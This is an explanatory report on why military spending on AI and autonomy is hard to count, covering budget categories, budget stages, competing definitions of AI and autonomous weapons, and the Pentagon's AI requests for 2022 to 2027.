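# Measuring military spending on AI and autonomy separately from general military modernisation

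## How military spending is counted, and why AI has no line of its own

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) in many forms, from software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs to drones that keep flying a route after losing their radio link. Almost no country has an official figure for how much it spends on AI for its armed forces. Governments publish their total military spending, and outsiders estimate how much of it goes to AI. Their estimates for a single country and year can differ more than tenfold. Claims about an AI arms race, chiefly between the United States and China, rely on these estimates. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, but much of it comes from how governments count military spending.

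### What counts as military expenditure

The usual source for total military spending is the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose database goes back to 1949. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* defines military spending as all current and capital spending (day-to-day costs and long-lasting assets) on the armed forces, defence ministries and other agencies with defence projects, paramilitary forces with military training and equipment, and military space activities. This includes soldiers' pay and pensions, fuel, repairs, weapons, research, bases, and military aid, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. The definition excludes civil defence and veterans' benefits.

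On this definition, world military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, up 2.9 per cent on 2024 after inflation, according to SIPRI (2026). European spending rose 14 per cent to $864 billion, and spending in Asia and Oceania rose 8.1 per cent to $681 billion. China accounted for an estimated $336 billion of the Asia and Oceania total, up 7.4 per cent. US spending fell 7.5 per cent to $954 billion.

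The fall in US military spending shows how little a total can reveal about weapons. Spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year. SIPRI notes in *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) that the US put more money into its own nuclear and conventional forces during the same year, so investment in new weapons grew while the total shrank. Congress has since approved over $1 trillion for 2026, and the president has proposed $1.5 trillion for 2027. In the same release, SIPRI discourages calling these totals "arms spending" because armaments usually account for a minority of them.

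SIPRI also says that its figures measure the resources spent on a military, not the strength they produce. It considers its data better suited to following one country over time than to close comparison between countries, since national definitions differ. The detail is poor for two of the three largest spenders, China and Russia. SIPRI's estimate for China is about 1.4 times the official defence budget, and SIPRI describes the available figures for military research funded outside that budget as "educated guesswork". Research is one of the first places to look for AI spending. SIPRI reports that in Russia a single category named "Classified residual" made up around 79 per cent of the National Defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

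### Money sorted by type of purchase

Where detail exists, finance ministries sort spending by what the money buys. Personnel covers wages and pensions. Operations and maintenance covers fuel, spare parts, exercises and repairs. Procurement pays for finished equipment, and research and development (R&D) pays for designing and testing equipment that isn't finished yet. Construction usually has its own heading.

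The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) requested $961.6 billion for 2026, according to *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac*, a report by Haelig and Sheers (2025) for the Washington think tank CNAS. Of this, $384.3 billion, or about 40 per cent, was for investment, meaning researching, designing and buying new systems. Most of the rest was for people and for running existing forces.

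Payroll recurs every year and a submarine takes a decade, so a treasury wants to track them in separate categories. But spending on a single technology can fall into several of these categories. A program that sorts satellite images is R&D while a laboratory is developing it and procurement when an army buys it installed in a drone. If the army rents it as an online service, the bill probably goes to operations and maintenance, and if uniformed programmers write it, much of the cost is personnel.

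The international reporting schemes have inherited this structure. NATO's annual report for 2025 includes the full list of its reporting lines at the back. Eleven cover major equipment, including missile systems, aircraft, artillery, combat vehicles, and ships and harbour craft. None of these is for AI. The closest is "Electronic and communications equipment", which would group any AI hardware with ordinary radios. R&D has two lines, one for research devoted to major equipment and one for everything else.

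NATO's published figures for each country are even less detailed, because they combine the lines into four categories. For the United States in 2025, NATO estimates 29.7 per cent for equipment, 27.3 per cent for personnel, 1.9 per cent for infrastructure and 41.1 per cent for "other". The last category includes research that isn't for a particular piece of major equipment. If the Pentagon paid for a language model to help intelligence analysts, the development cost could well be counted there, along with petrol and rent.

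The United Nations also has a standardised form, and its *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) reproduces the completed versions. The form's rows resemble NATO's, and its columns divide the same money by service, such as land, naval and air forces. It has no row for AI. Procurement includes "Electronics and communications", construction includes "Electronics facilities", and R&D again has two rows, one for basic and applied research and one for development, testing and evaluation.

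In practice, many of these rows are blank. Only 62 governments had reported when the UN compiled the 2025 document, and the United States, China and Russia were not among them. Of the 62, only 23 used the detailed form. Australia did, but entered all of its A$14.1 billion of procurement under "Other".

The European Union's scheme, as presented in the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), has no AI category either and places military IT systems under operations and maintenance. The agency does mention AI as a source of difficulty, because some research starts out civilian and turns out to have military uses, and ministries then have to decide whether to report it as defence research.

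Adding a line for AI next to "Aircraft" would count the AI inside an aircraft twice and make the total wrong. AI would have to be a second way of sorting the same money, as the UN's columns by service already are. It would also need an attribution rule that sets what share of a programme's cost counts as AI. NATO already has similar rules for other spending. It counts police and coast guards only in proportion to the part that has military training and equipment and could deploy abroad under military command. It counts the military part of a mixed civilian and military project only where a government can account for that part or estimate it. Neither NATO nor the UN has an equivalent rule for AI.

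### From request to payment

Even with perfect categories, there are several right answers to how much a military spent, because public money passes through stages. Suppose the US Army wants $100 million for software that picks out vehicles in drone video.

In the budget, the president asks Congress for the $100 million, which is the request. Congress can choose another figure, and grants $90 million by law, which is the appropriation. The Army now has permission to spend but has spent nothing. During the first fiscal year, which in the US runs from October to September, it signs contracts that legally commit $60 million, and it commits the other $30 million in the second year. These commitments are obligations. The contractor sends invoices as the work proceeds, and the government pays $20 million in the first year, $45 million in the second and $25 million in the third. These payments are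 outlays. The Senate glossary *Key Terms Related to Defense Spending* notes that outlays in one year may settle obligations from earlier years.

So the first-year cost of this programme is $100 million, $90 million, $60 million or $20 million, depending on the stage at which it is counted.

The fifth number, the contract ceiling, is often the one in the headline. It is the most the contract could pay if the Army used every option and placed every order. Suppose the ceiling is $400 million over five years. The Army does not have to spend anywhere near that much, and Congress has not yet granted money for the later years. A newspaper that reports a "$400 million AI contract" is quoting a figure twenty times the first year's payments.

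The gap between budget stages depends a lot on the kind of money. Military pay changes little between the request and the final law. A Congressional Research Service table for 2025 puts military personnel at $181.9 billion in the request, $183.7 billion in the House of Representatives' version, $180.7 billion in the Senate committee's and $182.4 billion in the final law. For Ukraine aid, Congress gave the Pentagon $127 billion in extra appropriations between 2022 and 2025, but the Pentagon had paid out only $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025, by SIPRI's count. A young AI programme with new suppliers probably resembles Ukraine aid more than military pay in this respect.

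Budget timing also complicates the count. When Congress has not passed a budget by October, it keeps the government running on stopgap funding. GAO, the congressional audit office, examined Pentagon accounts from 2013 to 2023 and found that stopgaps lasting over three months slowed obligations early in the year and sped them up later, especially in R&D and procurement. A rush of AI contracts in the summer may therefore be due only to a late budget.

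International totals mix the stages as well. NATO aims to record payments that governments have made or will make during the year, while for the most recent years SIPRI relies on adopted budgets and estimates, which it often revises. The revisions can be large. In June 2025 NATO (2025) estimated that Albania would devote 42 per cent of that year's defence spending to equipment, but the following spring's annual report put the share at 17 per cent. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) records that Albania's total also fell, from a planned 2.01 per cent of national income (GDP) to 1.48 per cent, when official spending data replaced the plans. An AI share calculated from the June figures would have counted money that Albania did not spend.

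### Modernisation, and one aircraft in three accounts

Military modernisation covers all spending to develop, buy or upgrade equipment, whether or not the equipment contains AI, though writers on defence often treat AI and modernisation as nearly the same thing. NATO members have agreed to put at least 20 per cent of their defence spending into major equipment and the R&D that goes with it, a share that NATO calls "a crucial indicator for the scale and pace of modernisation". A new howitzer raises that share as much as a self-steering drone of the same price. According to SIPRI, the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its Columbia-class nuclear-armed submarines and $13.9 billion to its Virginia-class submarines in 2025, all of which counts as modernisation regardless of what software the boats carry.

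A single modernisation project also moves between accounts as it matures. Haelig and Sheers describe the usual American path. The R&D account funds the early science and then a prototype. Once the system has passed its tests, the procurement account funds bulk purchases, and R&D spending on it typically drops. Someone who tracked military AI through the R&D account alone could therefore record a fall in AI spending in the same year that an AI-equipped weapon reached the troops.

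Then there is the matter of parts. Imagine a new combat aircraft with software that helps it choose a route, and a data centre on the ground where engineers train that software. The natural places for them in the two main reporting schemes are these:

| Item | United Nations form | NATO line | NATO published category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft | Aircraft and engines | Aircraft | Equipment |
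| Developing its software | Development, testing and evaluation | R&D devoted to major equipment | Equipment |
| The data centre building | Electronics facilities | National military construction | Infrastructure |

The project falls under three separate accounts on the UN form, and the electricity and technicians for the data centre will add a fourth, under operations. In the United States, the building may be funded by a different law from the rest of the project, because Congress usually funds military construction through a separate bill.

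In an invented example, the aircraft costs $1,000 million, the software $80 million and the data centre $50 million. An analyst who counts only the software reports $80 million of AI spending. Another, who reasons that the aircraft is an AI-enabled system and the data centre exists to serve it, reports $1,130 million, about 14 times as much. Both read the same budget and added correctly. All $1,130 million is modernisation spending, but how much of it is AI-specific depends entirely on the attribution rule.

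### What rests on the missing number

The arms-race claim is the most obvious case. Suppose a European country always spends 1 per cent of its military budget on AI. If its budget grows by 14 per cent, the European average for 2025, its AI spending also grows by 14 per cent. The country's priorities have not changed, but on a chart it appears to be racing to arm itself with AI. SIPRI links the European rise mainly to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about American protection. To identify a race in AI specifically, one would need to know at least whether AI's share of the budget had changed, and the standard accounts do not include that share.

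The UN's form for reporting military spending dates from 1981 and grew out of proposals to cut the budgets of the biggest military powers. The cuts never came about, and the form's purpose gradually shifted towards openness and trust between governments, according to *Military Expenditure*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A treaty to limit spending on military AI would be harder to write than one on total budgets, since the parties would first have to agree on a number that none of them currently reports.

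Loosely defined spending figures cause harm even without a treaty. In 2025 NATO members agreed that up to 1.5 per cent of GDP in "defence- and security-related" spending could count towards their new target, with little guidance on what qualifies. SIPRI describes a reported Italian attempt to include a bridge to Sicily. It warns that inflated or inconsistent figures can distort how states judge the balance of forces and the threats they face. "AI" is at least as vague a label as "security-related". A ministry that wants to look modern has an incentive to apply it broadly, and a rival's planners may take the resulting figure at face value.

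National parliaments have the same difficulty. Legislators vote on aircraft, research and buildings, usually in separate budget lines and sometimes in separate bills, but never on AI as a whole. A member who wants to know whether military AI spending doubled last year has to work out the figure from those lines or accept whatever total the ministry provides.

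## Deciding what counts as AI, automation and autonomy

Anyone adding up military spending on AI has to decide which programmes contain AI and how much of each programme's cost to count. Official definitions help identify the programmes, although the United States uses several definitions at once and they cover different things. Analysts have to decide for themselves what share of the cost to count, because the definitions don't specify it.

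### Official definitions of AI

The main military definition in US law is section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, one of the yearly laws in which Congress sets defence policy. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, reproduces its list of what AI includes. Shortened, the five entries are:

- any artificial system that works in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from data
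- a system that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, communication or physical action
- a system meant to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task
- a system meant to act rationally, such as a robot that perceives, plans and acts to reach a goal

A system needs to fit only one entry on the list. Because the law introduces the list with "includes", a system that fits none of the entries isn't clearly excluded.

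Dalton, a former US Navy engineer now at the think tank R Street, sees practical reasons for this breadth. New techniques will probably fit somewhere on the list, and one senior official can oversee very different projects under it. But the list has no thresholds. It doesn't specify how much human oversight is "significant", and its entry on techniques could arguably include basic statistical models and ordinary rule-based software. Dalton warns of "AI washing", where an office labels a conventional system as AI to attract money or prestige. Dalton's examples are commercial (streaming recommendations, smart appliances), so they don't establish how often military offices do it. Still, relabelling alone could increase any total based on section 238(g).

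Section 238 also told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019. The government still had no official definition that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). However, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy described AI as machines doing work that would "normally require human intelligence". The word "normally" is a problem because computers have planned routes for decades, and people can reasonably disagree about whether route planning still normally requires human intelligence. Under this wording, a programme could drop out of the AI total just because the public got used to what it does.

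GAO recommended that the Pentagon settle on common terms, and in September 2023 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer issued a memo called the *Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Lexicon*. Officials told GAO that they would base their AI terms on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Common terms should make two offices more likely to mean the same thing by "machine learning", but they don't help a budget officer decide whether a radar upgrade with a little machine learning belongs in the AI total.

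More recent documents often use another definition. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, rather than from section 238(g). *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces the 2020 wording to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The EU's AI Act also builds on the OECD's definition, so the OECD's is the most useful one to compare with the Pentagon's.

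The OECD's 2019 definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reprints, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The OECD updated the definition in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The 2019 version does not require a system to learn or to resemble a human. It covers only systems, whereas the Pentagon's list in section 238(g) also covers techniques. A university grant to improve training methods, with no product planned, therefore fits the Pentagon's list better than the OECD's definition.

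Drafters of legislation have treated the 2020 and section 238(g) definitions of AI as different. One U.S. Senate bill used the 2020 definition and then added the five entries of section 238(g), which would have been unnecessary if the definitions matched. A 2026 congressional bill uses the 2020 definition alone. Cavello and colleagues assume that no single definition is correct, which seems right for spending figures. But an AI total is then hard to interpret unless its compilers name the definition they used.

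### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Pentagon has a separate directive for autonomy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Autonomous weapons that a person can watch and stop in time form a subclass called operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it may handle tasks such as tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot and homing in by itself.

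*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this test as functional, not physical. The test depends on the human's role in targeting, not on what the weapon is made of or whether it uses AI. When the directive came out, a Pentagon official said that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities" (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

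The directive is also narrower than its title might suggest. It leaves out unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber weapons, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. An analyst who used it to identify autonomy spending would therefore miss autonomous unarmed vehicles, such as a supply drone that finds its own way to a forward base. Analysts can't use an international definition instead, because states have not agreed on one for lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

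The American definition may change soon. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews thereafter. The deadline fell in early September 2026, but news coverage up to the start of December does not mention a new version, so the 2023 wording appears to stand. A Senate committee has also approved text that would write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the text would spell out what the directive means by "appropriate levels of human judgment", for instance by requiring that operators be able to terminate an attack.

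A CSIS paper proposes a larger change. It argues that the software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets to many drones can itself select and engage targets, and that the Pentagon should treat such software as an autonomous weapon. Budget analysts now count this command software as communications or intelligence spending. If they reclassified it as weapons spending, recorded spending on autonomous weapons would jump even if the Pentagon bought nothing new that year.

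### A piloted drone, a ship's gun and a drone that hunts

"Uncrewed", "automated" and "autonomous" mean different things, though writers on defence often use them interchangeably. Three weapons illustrate how much the meanings can differ.

An armed drone flown by a pilot at a ground station is uncrewed, because nobody is aboard. A person still chooses each target, so Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. An autopilot may hold the drone level, but that is automation, a fixed procedure that runs without a person doing each step. CSIS points out that nearly all of today's drones need a continuous link to a human operator, and that most become useless if jamming or distance cuts it.

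The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it finds an approaching object by radar, checks the object's speed and course against pre-set criteria, and fires. None of this requires machine learning, but the gun selects and engages targets without further input, so it counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive. It is exempt from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need because it defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave little time to react.

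The gun is both automated and autonomous. Automation describes how it works, which is by fixed rules, while autonomy describes what it does without a person, including choosing a target.

Whether the gun counts as AI depends on the definition. It arguably meets the first entry in section 238(g), because it operates in unpredictable conditions without much oversight once a sailor has switched it on. It also arguably meets the OECD's 2019 wording, because it makes decisions that affect a real environment to meet an objective people have set. Few engineers would call it AI, but an analyst who applied either text literally could add decades of spending on naval guns to the AI total.

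The V2U, a Russian attack drone, comes closest to the popular image of an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can reportedly use AI to recognise, select and attack targets without an operator. The account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and analysts disagree about how well the drone does this. CSIS calls the V2U the closest anyone has come to full autonomy aboard the drone itself, which implies that it falls short, but later in the same paper says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

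| | Remotely piloted armed drone | Phalanx in automatic mode | V2U, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aboard | None | Ship's crew | None |
| Who chooses the target | Remote operator | The gun, by fixed rules | The drone, using AI |
| Needs machine learning | No | No | Probably |
| Class under Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |

An analyst who used "uncrewed" as a stand-in for "autonomous" would wrongly count the piloted drone and wrongly leave out the gun. The Pentagon's own wording makes this mistake easy to make. In September 2026 the defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A cheap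 drone that a soldier steers by video fits that mission. If the command gets its own budget, some of the money may buy aircraft with little autonomy.

### One machine, many functions

Calling a whole machine autonomous is rarely useful. A drone on an attack has to stay level, follow a route, cope with jamming, spot vehicles, choose one, and hit it. Software can do any of these tasks while a person does the others.

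In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian airfields with quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, and onboard vision software helped to identify and rank targets, but human operators still made the final choice of target on their screens. The drones had high autonomy in navigation but low autonomy in target selection, so a single autonomy label would misdescribe them.

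A military can also change a weapon's level of autonomy without changing the machine. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. Just Security interprets this to mean that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is used as a semi-autonomous one. The purchase price is the same either way, so a budget line for the drone can't show which class it belongs to, and a change of orders could change its class at no cost.

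Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

The category can also become unclear during a flight. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group that an operator may select, but "any tank of this model" does not. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against one formation, which scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected the targets.

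When measuring spending, it is sensible to record each of a system's functions separately. An entry such as "navigates without a link; operator selects targets" is more useful to a budget analyst than "autonomous drone", because navigation software and target-recognition software may have separate development contracts. With only the broader label, the analyst can find a price for the whole aircraft but cannot divide it by function.

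### Four rings of spending

Once an analyst knows what counts as AI, it helps to sort the money by how close it is to the AI itself. Spending falls roughly into four rings, from the centre outwards:

- AI software and research, such as a project to teach a program to recognise ships in satellite images
- AI built into weapons, such as the target-recognition software and its processor inside a missile
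- enabling goods, including chips, data, networks and cloud computing
- the platforms that carry AI, such as aircraft, ships and vehicles

The innermost ring is the easiest definition to defend, but it is also the most likely to produce an undercount because it leaves out most of what soldiers would recognise as military AI. Costs in the second ring are often included in the price of a weapon and not listed separately.

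Enabling goods are hard to classify because they also support other work. A military data centre may both train image-recognition models and run the payroll. The White House memorandum uses the term "AI technology stack" to cover chips, servers, cloud services, data labelling, models, security measures and applications. That includes the first ring, the enabling goods and probably some of the AI in weapons, but not the aircraft. The memorandum also orders a plan for secure AI computing facilities. A count limited to software and research would exclude those facilities, while one based on the whole stack would include at least their computers.

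Platforms make up most of any total that includes them, because a ship or an aircraft usually costs far more than its software. Platforms are also where AI spending is hardest to separate from general modernisation, as in the previous section's example of the combat aircraft and its data centre.

Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, report on a Stanford workshop where more than 150 specialists ran into similar problems with civilian figures. They note that the definition of AI affects estimates of both public and private investment. Some participants preferred to track parts of the field, such as computer vision, instead of AI as a whole. This could work for military spending too. "Spending on software that recognises objects in images" covers less than "AI spending", but two analysts would be more likely to arrive at the same number for it.

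### Three ways to divide the cost

The rings sort spending by type. To get a total, an analyst also needs to decide how much of each programme to include. The general formula is

A = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where A is AI-specific spending, cᵢ is the cost of programme i, and wᵢ is the share of that cost attributed to AI. The sign Σ means that one multiplies the two for every programme and adds up the results. Suppose a budget has a $10 million AI research project with a share of 1, a $50 million data centre that spends 60 per cent of its computing time on AI, and $200 million of howitzers with no AI. The total is 10 + (0.6 × 50) + 0, or $40 million. The costs should all come from the same stage of the budget, since mixing requests with outlays would spoil the sum.

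Most of the disagreement is about w. Consider an invented aircraft that costs $30 million, of which $3 million is autonomy software. Without that software it would need a simpler autopilot costing $1 million, so the plain version would cost $28 million. Three attribution rules give three answers:

| Rule | How to find w | w for the aircraft | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 1 if the programme contains AI, otherwise 0 | 1 | $30 million |
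| Component cost | Cost of the AI parts ÷ total cost | 0.10 | $3 million |
| Extra cost | (Total cost − cost without AI) ÷ total cost | about 0.07 | $2 million |

For a fleet of 100, the figures become $3 billion, $300 million and $200 million.

The full-cost rule needs the least information, because the analyst only has to know whether AI is present. It suits questions about how much of a force depends on AI, since all $30 million of aircraft might be useless if a rival found a way to fool the autonomy software. It is a poor measure of money spent on AI, because an analyst could apply the same rule to stealth coatings and satellite navigation, and the three totals together might well exceed the entire procurement budget.

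Component cost is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how much AI a military buys, or whether AI is taking a larger share of modernisation spending. It requires a price breakdown, which contractors may not publish, and a decision about which parts are AI. For example, if the software runs on a special $1 million computer, the analyst has to decide whether to count the computer.

Software is expensive to develop and almost free to copy. According to Mishra and colleagues, the economist Dan Rock warned at the Stanford workshop that figures for investment in AI may therefore be a poor guide to its value. Suppose the $3 million is each aircraft's share of a $300 million development project, spread over 100 aircraft. If the air force orders 200 instead, the share falls to $1.5 million, although every aircraft carries the same software. If development was funded from the research account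 years earlier, the purchase price may include almost nothing for AI.

The extra-cost rule suits a legislator who has to decide whether autonomy is worth paying for. However, someone has to imagine the aircraft without AI, and there may be more than one plausible version. The $28 million figure assumed a simple autopilot. The realistic alternative might instead be a remotely piloted model, which needs no autonomy software but requires $4 million of ground equipment and satellite links per aircraft. If that version costs $31 million, the extra cost of AI is minus $1 million, because autonomy saves money. A negative number answers the legislator's question, but it would be absurd as a measure of how much AI the air force bought.

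The choice of rule affects trends as well as totals. If the invented aircraft gets a better engine and its price rises from $30 million to $40 million, with the software unchanged, AI spending per aircraft rises by a third under the full-cost rule but stays the same under the component rule. If a manufacturer adds $200,000 of AI software to a $30 million aircraft that had none before, the component rule adds $200,000 to the AI total, while the full-cost rule adds the whole new price of $30.2 million. A full-cost total will therefore tend to rise whenever a military modernises equipment that has some AI in it, so it is a poor way to tell whether AI spending is growing faster than the rest of the budget.

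## What the Pentagon's own AI and autonomy totals contain

In most recent years, the Pentagon has attached a total for AI, or for AI and autonomy together, to its budget request. These totals are the closest thing the United States has to an official figure for military AI spending, but they are the amounts the Pentagon requested, not the amounts Congress appropriated.

| Fiscal year | Request | What the figure covers |
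|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $874 million | AI |
| 2023 | No figure | |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy, including whole drones |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | A one-off package of drones, drone defences, AI computing and AI projects |

On paper, the request grew 117-fold in five years, but a good deal of that growth comes from changes in the right-hand column, which varies almost as much as the middle one.

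### The requests for 2022 to 2026

The Pentagon's request for AI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, then stayed at $1.8 billion for 2025, even though interest in AI had surged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It is hard to know whether these totals reflect real changes in planned AI spending. Officials could not immediately list the programmes that made up the $1.8 billion when asked. Without a list, outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon counted whole programmes or only their AI components, or whether the 2024 and 2025 totals cover the same programmes. The 2024 request went to Congress in March 2023, six months before the Pentagon issued its common lexicon of AI terms, so different offices may well have meant different things by "AI".

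The official series also lacks a figure for 2023. Commercial firms have published keyword counts that include that year, but each follows its own rules, so their numbers can't simply fill the gap.

The 2026 request of $13.4 billion was more than seven times the 2025 request. Of that, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones and only about $0.2 billion was for AI and automation technology itself. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) describes the whole sum as money for "autonomous systems", which is a better label than AI. At least part of the increase comes from a change in what the total includes, because the Pentagon was already buying drones before 2026 and the earlier AI totals were far too small to have included their full cost.

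How large a part is unclear. Comparing $1.8 billion with $13.4 billion gives a rise of over 600 per cent, while comparing it with the $0.2 billion for AI technology alone gives a fall of nearly 90 per cent. I doubt either percentage reflects the real change in spending. The $1.8 billion probably included some AI inside weapons and command systems, which the $0.2 billion leaves out, and the $13.4 billion includes airframes, engines and cameras.

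### The 2027 package

The 2027 figure comes from an unusual part of the budget. Most Pentagon money is discretionary, which means Congress grants it every year in appropriations laws. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $1,100 billion in discretionary money and another $350 billion in mandatory spending, which in this case means one-off money from a separate law. The administration hoped to pass that law through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority, so the governing party may not need the other party's votes.

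The two requests total $1,450 billion, which is the Pentagon's full request. News reports usually give $1.5 trillion, a rounded total for national defence that includes spending outside the Pentagon, mainly the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $350 billion into eight sections. "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" is the second largest at $102.5 billion, after the defence industrial base, and contains four programmes. The overview splits the largest programme, Drone Dominance, into five parts.

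| Item | Request ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone Dominance** | **53.6** | |
| Purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, at sea and underwater |
| Counter-drone defence | 14.4 | Fixed and mobile defences and interceptors, with protection for over 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms, commercial transport |
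| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software, controls and interfaces that let systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep |
| **Sovereign AI infrastructure** | **46.0** | Computing centres and portable computing units |
| **AI-enabled deterrence** | **2.4** | Classified |
| **AI pace-setting projects** | **0.5** | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

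Drone Dominance takes more than half of the package, and most of it is not AI in any narrow sense. The Pentagon sought $13.5 billion for contested logistics, which means keeping drones supplied while an enemy tries to prevent it. That is three times as much as it sought for the software that would let the drones cooperate. The $14.4 billion for counter-drone defence covers some interceptors that steer themselves, but it also covers fixed defences, which count as autonomy spending only in the sense that their targets may be autonomous. The overview does not give separate figures for the two.

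Sovereign AI infrastructure is much closer to AI. The Pentagon says its existing clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, are scattered and were bought ad hoc. It wants large shared computing centres in the United States and abroad, some of them next to military commands, plus containerised computers that can travel with troops. The overview describes this as a shift to government-owned infrastructure, although the $46.0 billion would also support some facilities that contractors own and run.

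About the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence, the public text says only that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The details are classified.

The budget lines listed at the end of the overview show how little the usual accounts would help someone looking for AI spending. All of Drone Dominance is on a single R&D line, under component development and prototypes, so even leased warehouses and training exercises are classified as prototype development. The AI computing money is in procurement ($33.7 billion) and operations and maintenance ($12.3 billion), with none in R&D. An analyst who used the R&D account to track military AI would therefore find $56.5 billion in this package, of which $49.1 billion would be for drone purchases, drone defences, logistics and training. The analyst would miss all $46.0 billion for AI computing.

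Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the military's Joint Staff, explained the choice of R&D funding to reporters. He said the money would support capabilities that change within weeks, and that the Pentagon can buy items with R&D funds as long as it doesn't typically buy one thing in bulk. At the same briefing, Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller (the Pentagon's chief budget official), said the drone money was "all going into existing systems and technologies". Whitney's description sounds like development, while Hurst's sounds like procurement. Both may be true of different drones, but the public budget line doesn't show which description fits better.

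### Three totals from one package

The package is a good worked example because it is official and itemised, and its items sum to the total. The formula from the previous section, A = Σ wᵢcᵢ, multiplies each item's cost by the share of it that counts as AI. The simplest approach here is to set each share to 1 or 0 and see how the total changes as more items are counted.

A strict total includes collaborative autonomy, AI-enabled deterrence and the pace-setting projects:

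4.5 + 2.4 + 0.5 = $7.4 billion

Adding the computing infrastructure gives:

7.4 + 46.0 = $53.4 billion

Counting the whole package gives $102.5 billion.

| Rule | Total ($ billion) | Share of the $1,450 billion topline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.4 | 0.5% |
| With computing infrastructure | 53.4 | 3.7% |
| Everything in the package | 102.5 | 7.1% |

The widest total is almost 14 times the strict one. The gap comes entirely from the choice of which rows of a public table to include, not from estimates of secret budgets or currency conversions.

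The strict total may still include spending on things other than AI. Nearly a third of it is the classified $2.4 billion, which counts as AI only because of its name. Collaborative autonomy covers interfaces and testing with real vehicles as well as software, and some of the software may follow fixed rules without machine learning. Leaving out collaborative autonomy for that reason would reduce the total to $2.9 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the topline.

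The strict total is also too low in one respect, because it gives the purchased drones a share of 0, although many of them will presumably carry navigation or target-recognition software. The overview does not give a price for that software. If AI made up 10 per cent of the cost of both the purchased drones and the counter-drone defences, the strict total would rise by $3.1 billion to $10.5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the topline. At 30 per cent, it would reach $16.8 billion, or 1.2 per cent. The 10 and 30 per cent shares are invented, but even the higher one leaves the total far below $53.4 billion. For this package, the total depends much more on whether computing counts as AI than on what share of a drone's cost does.

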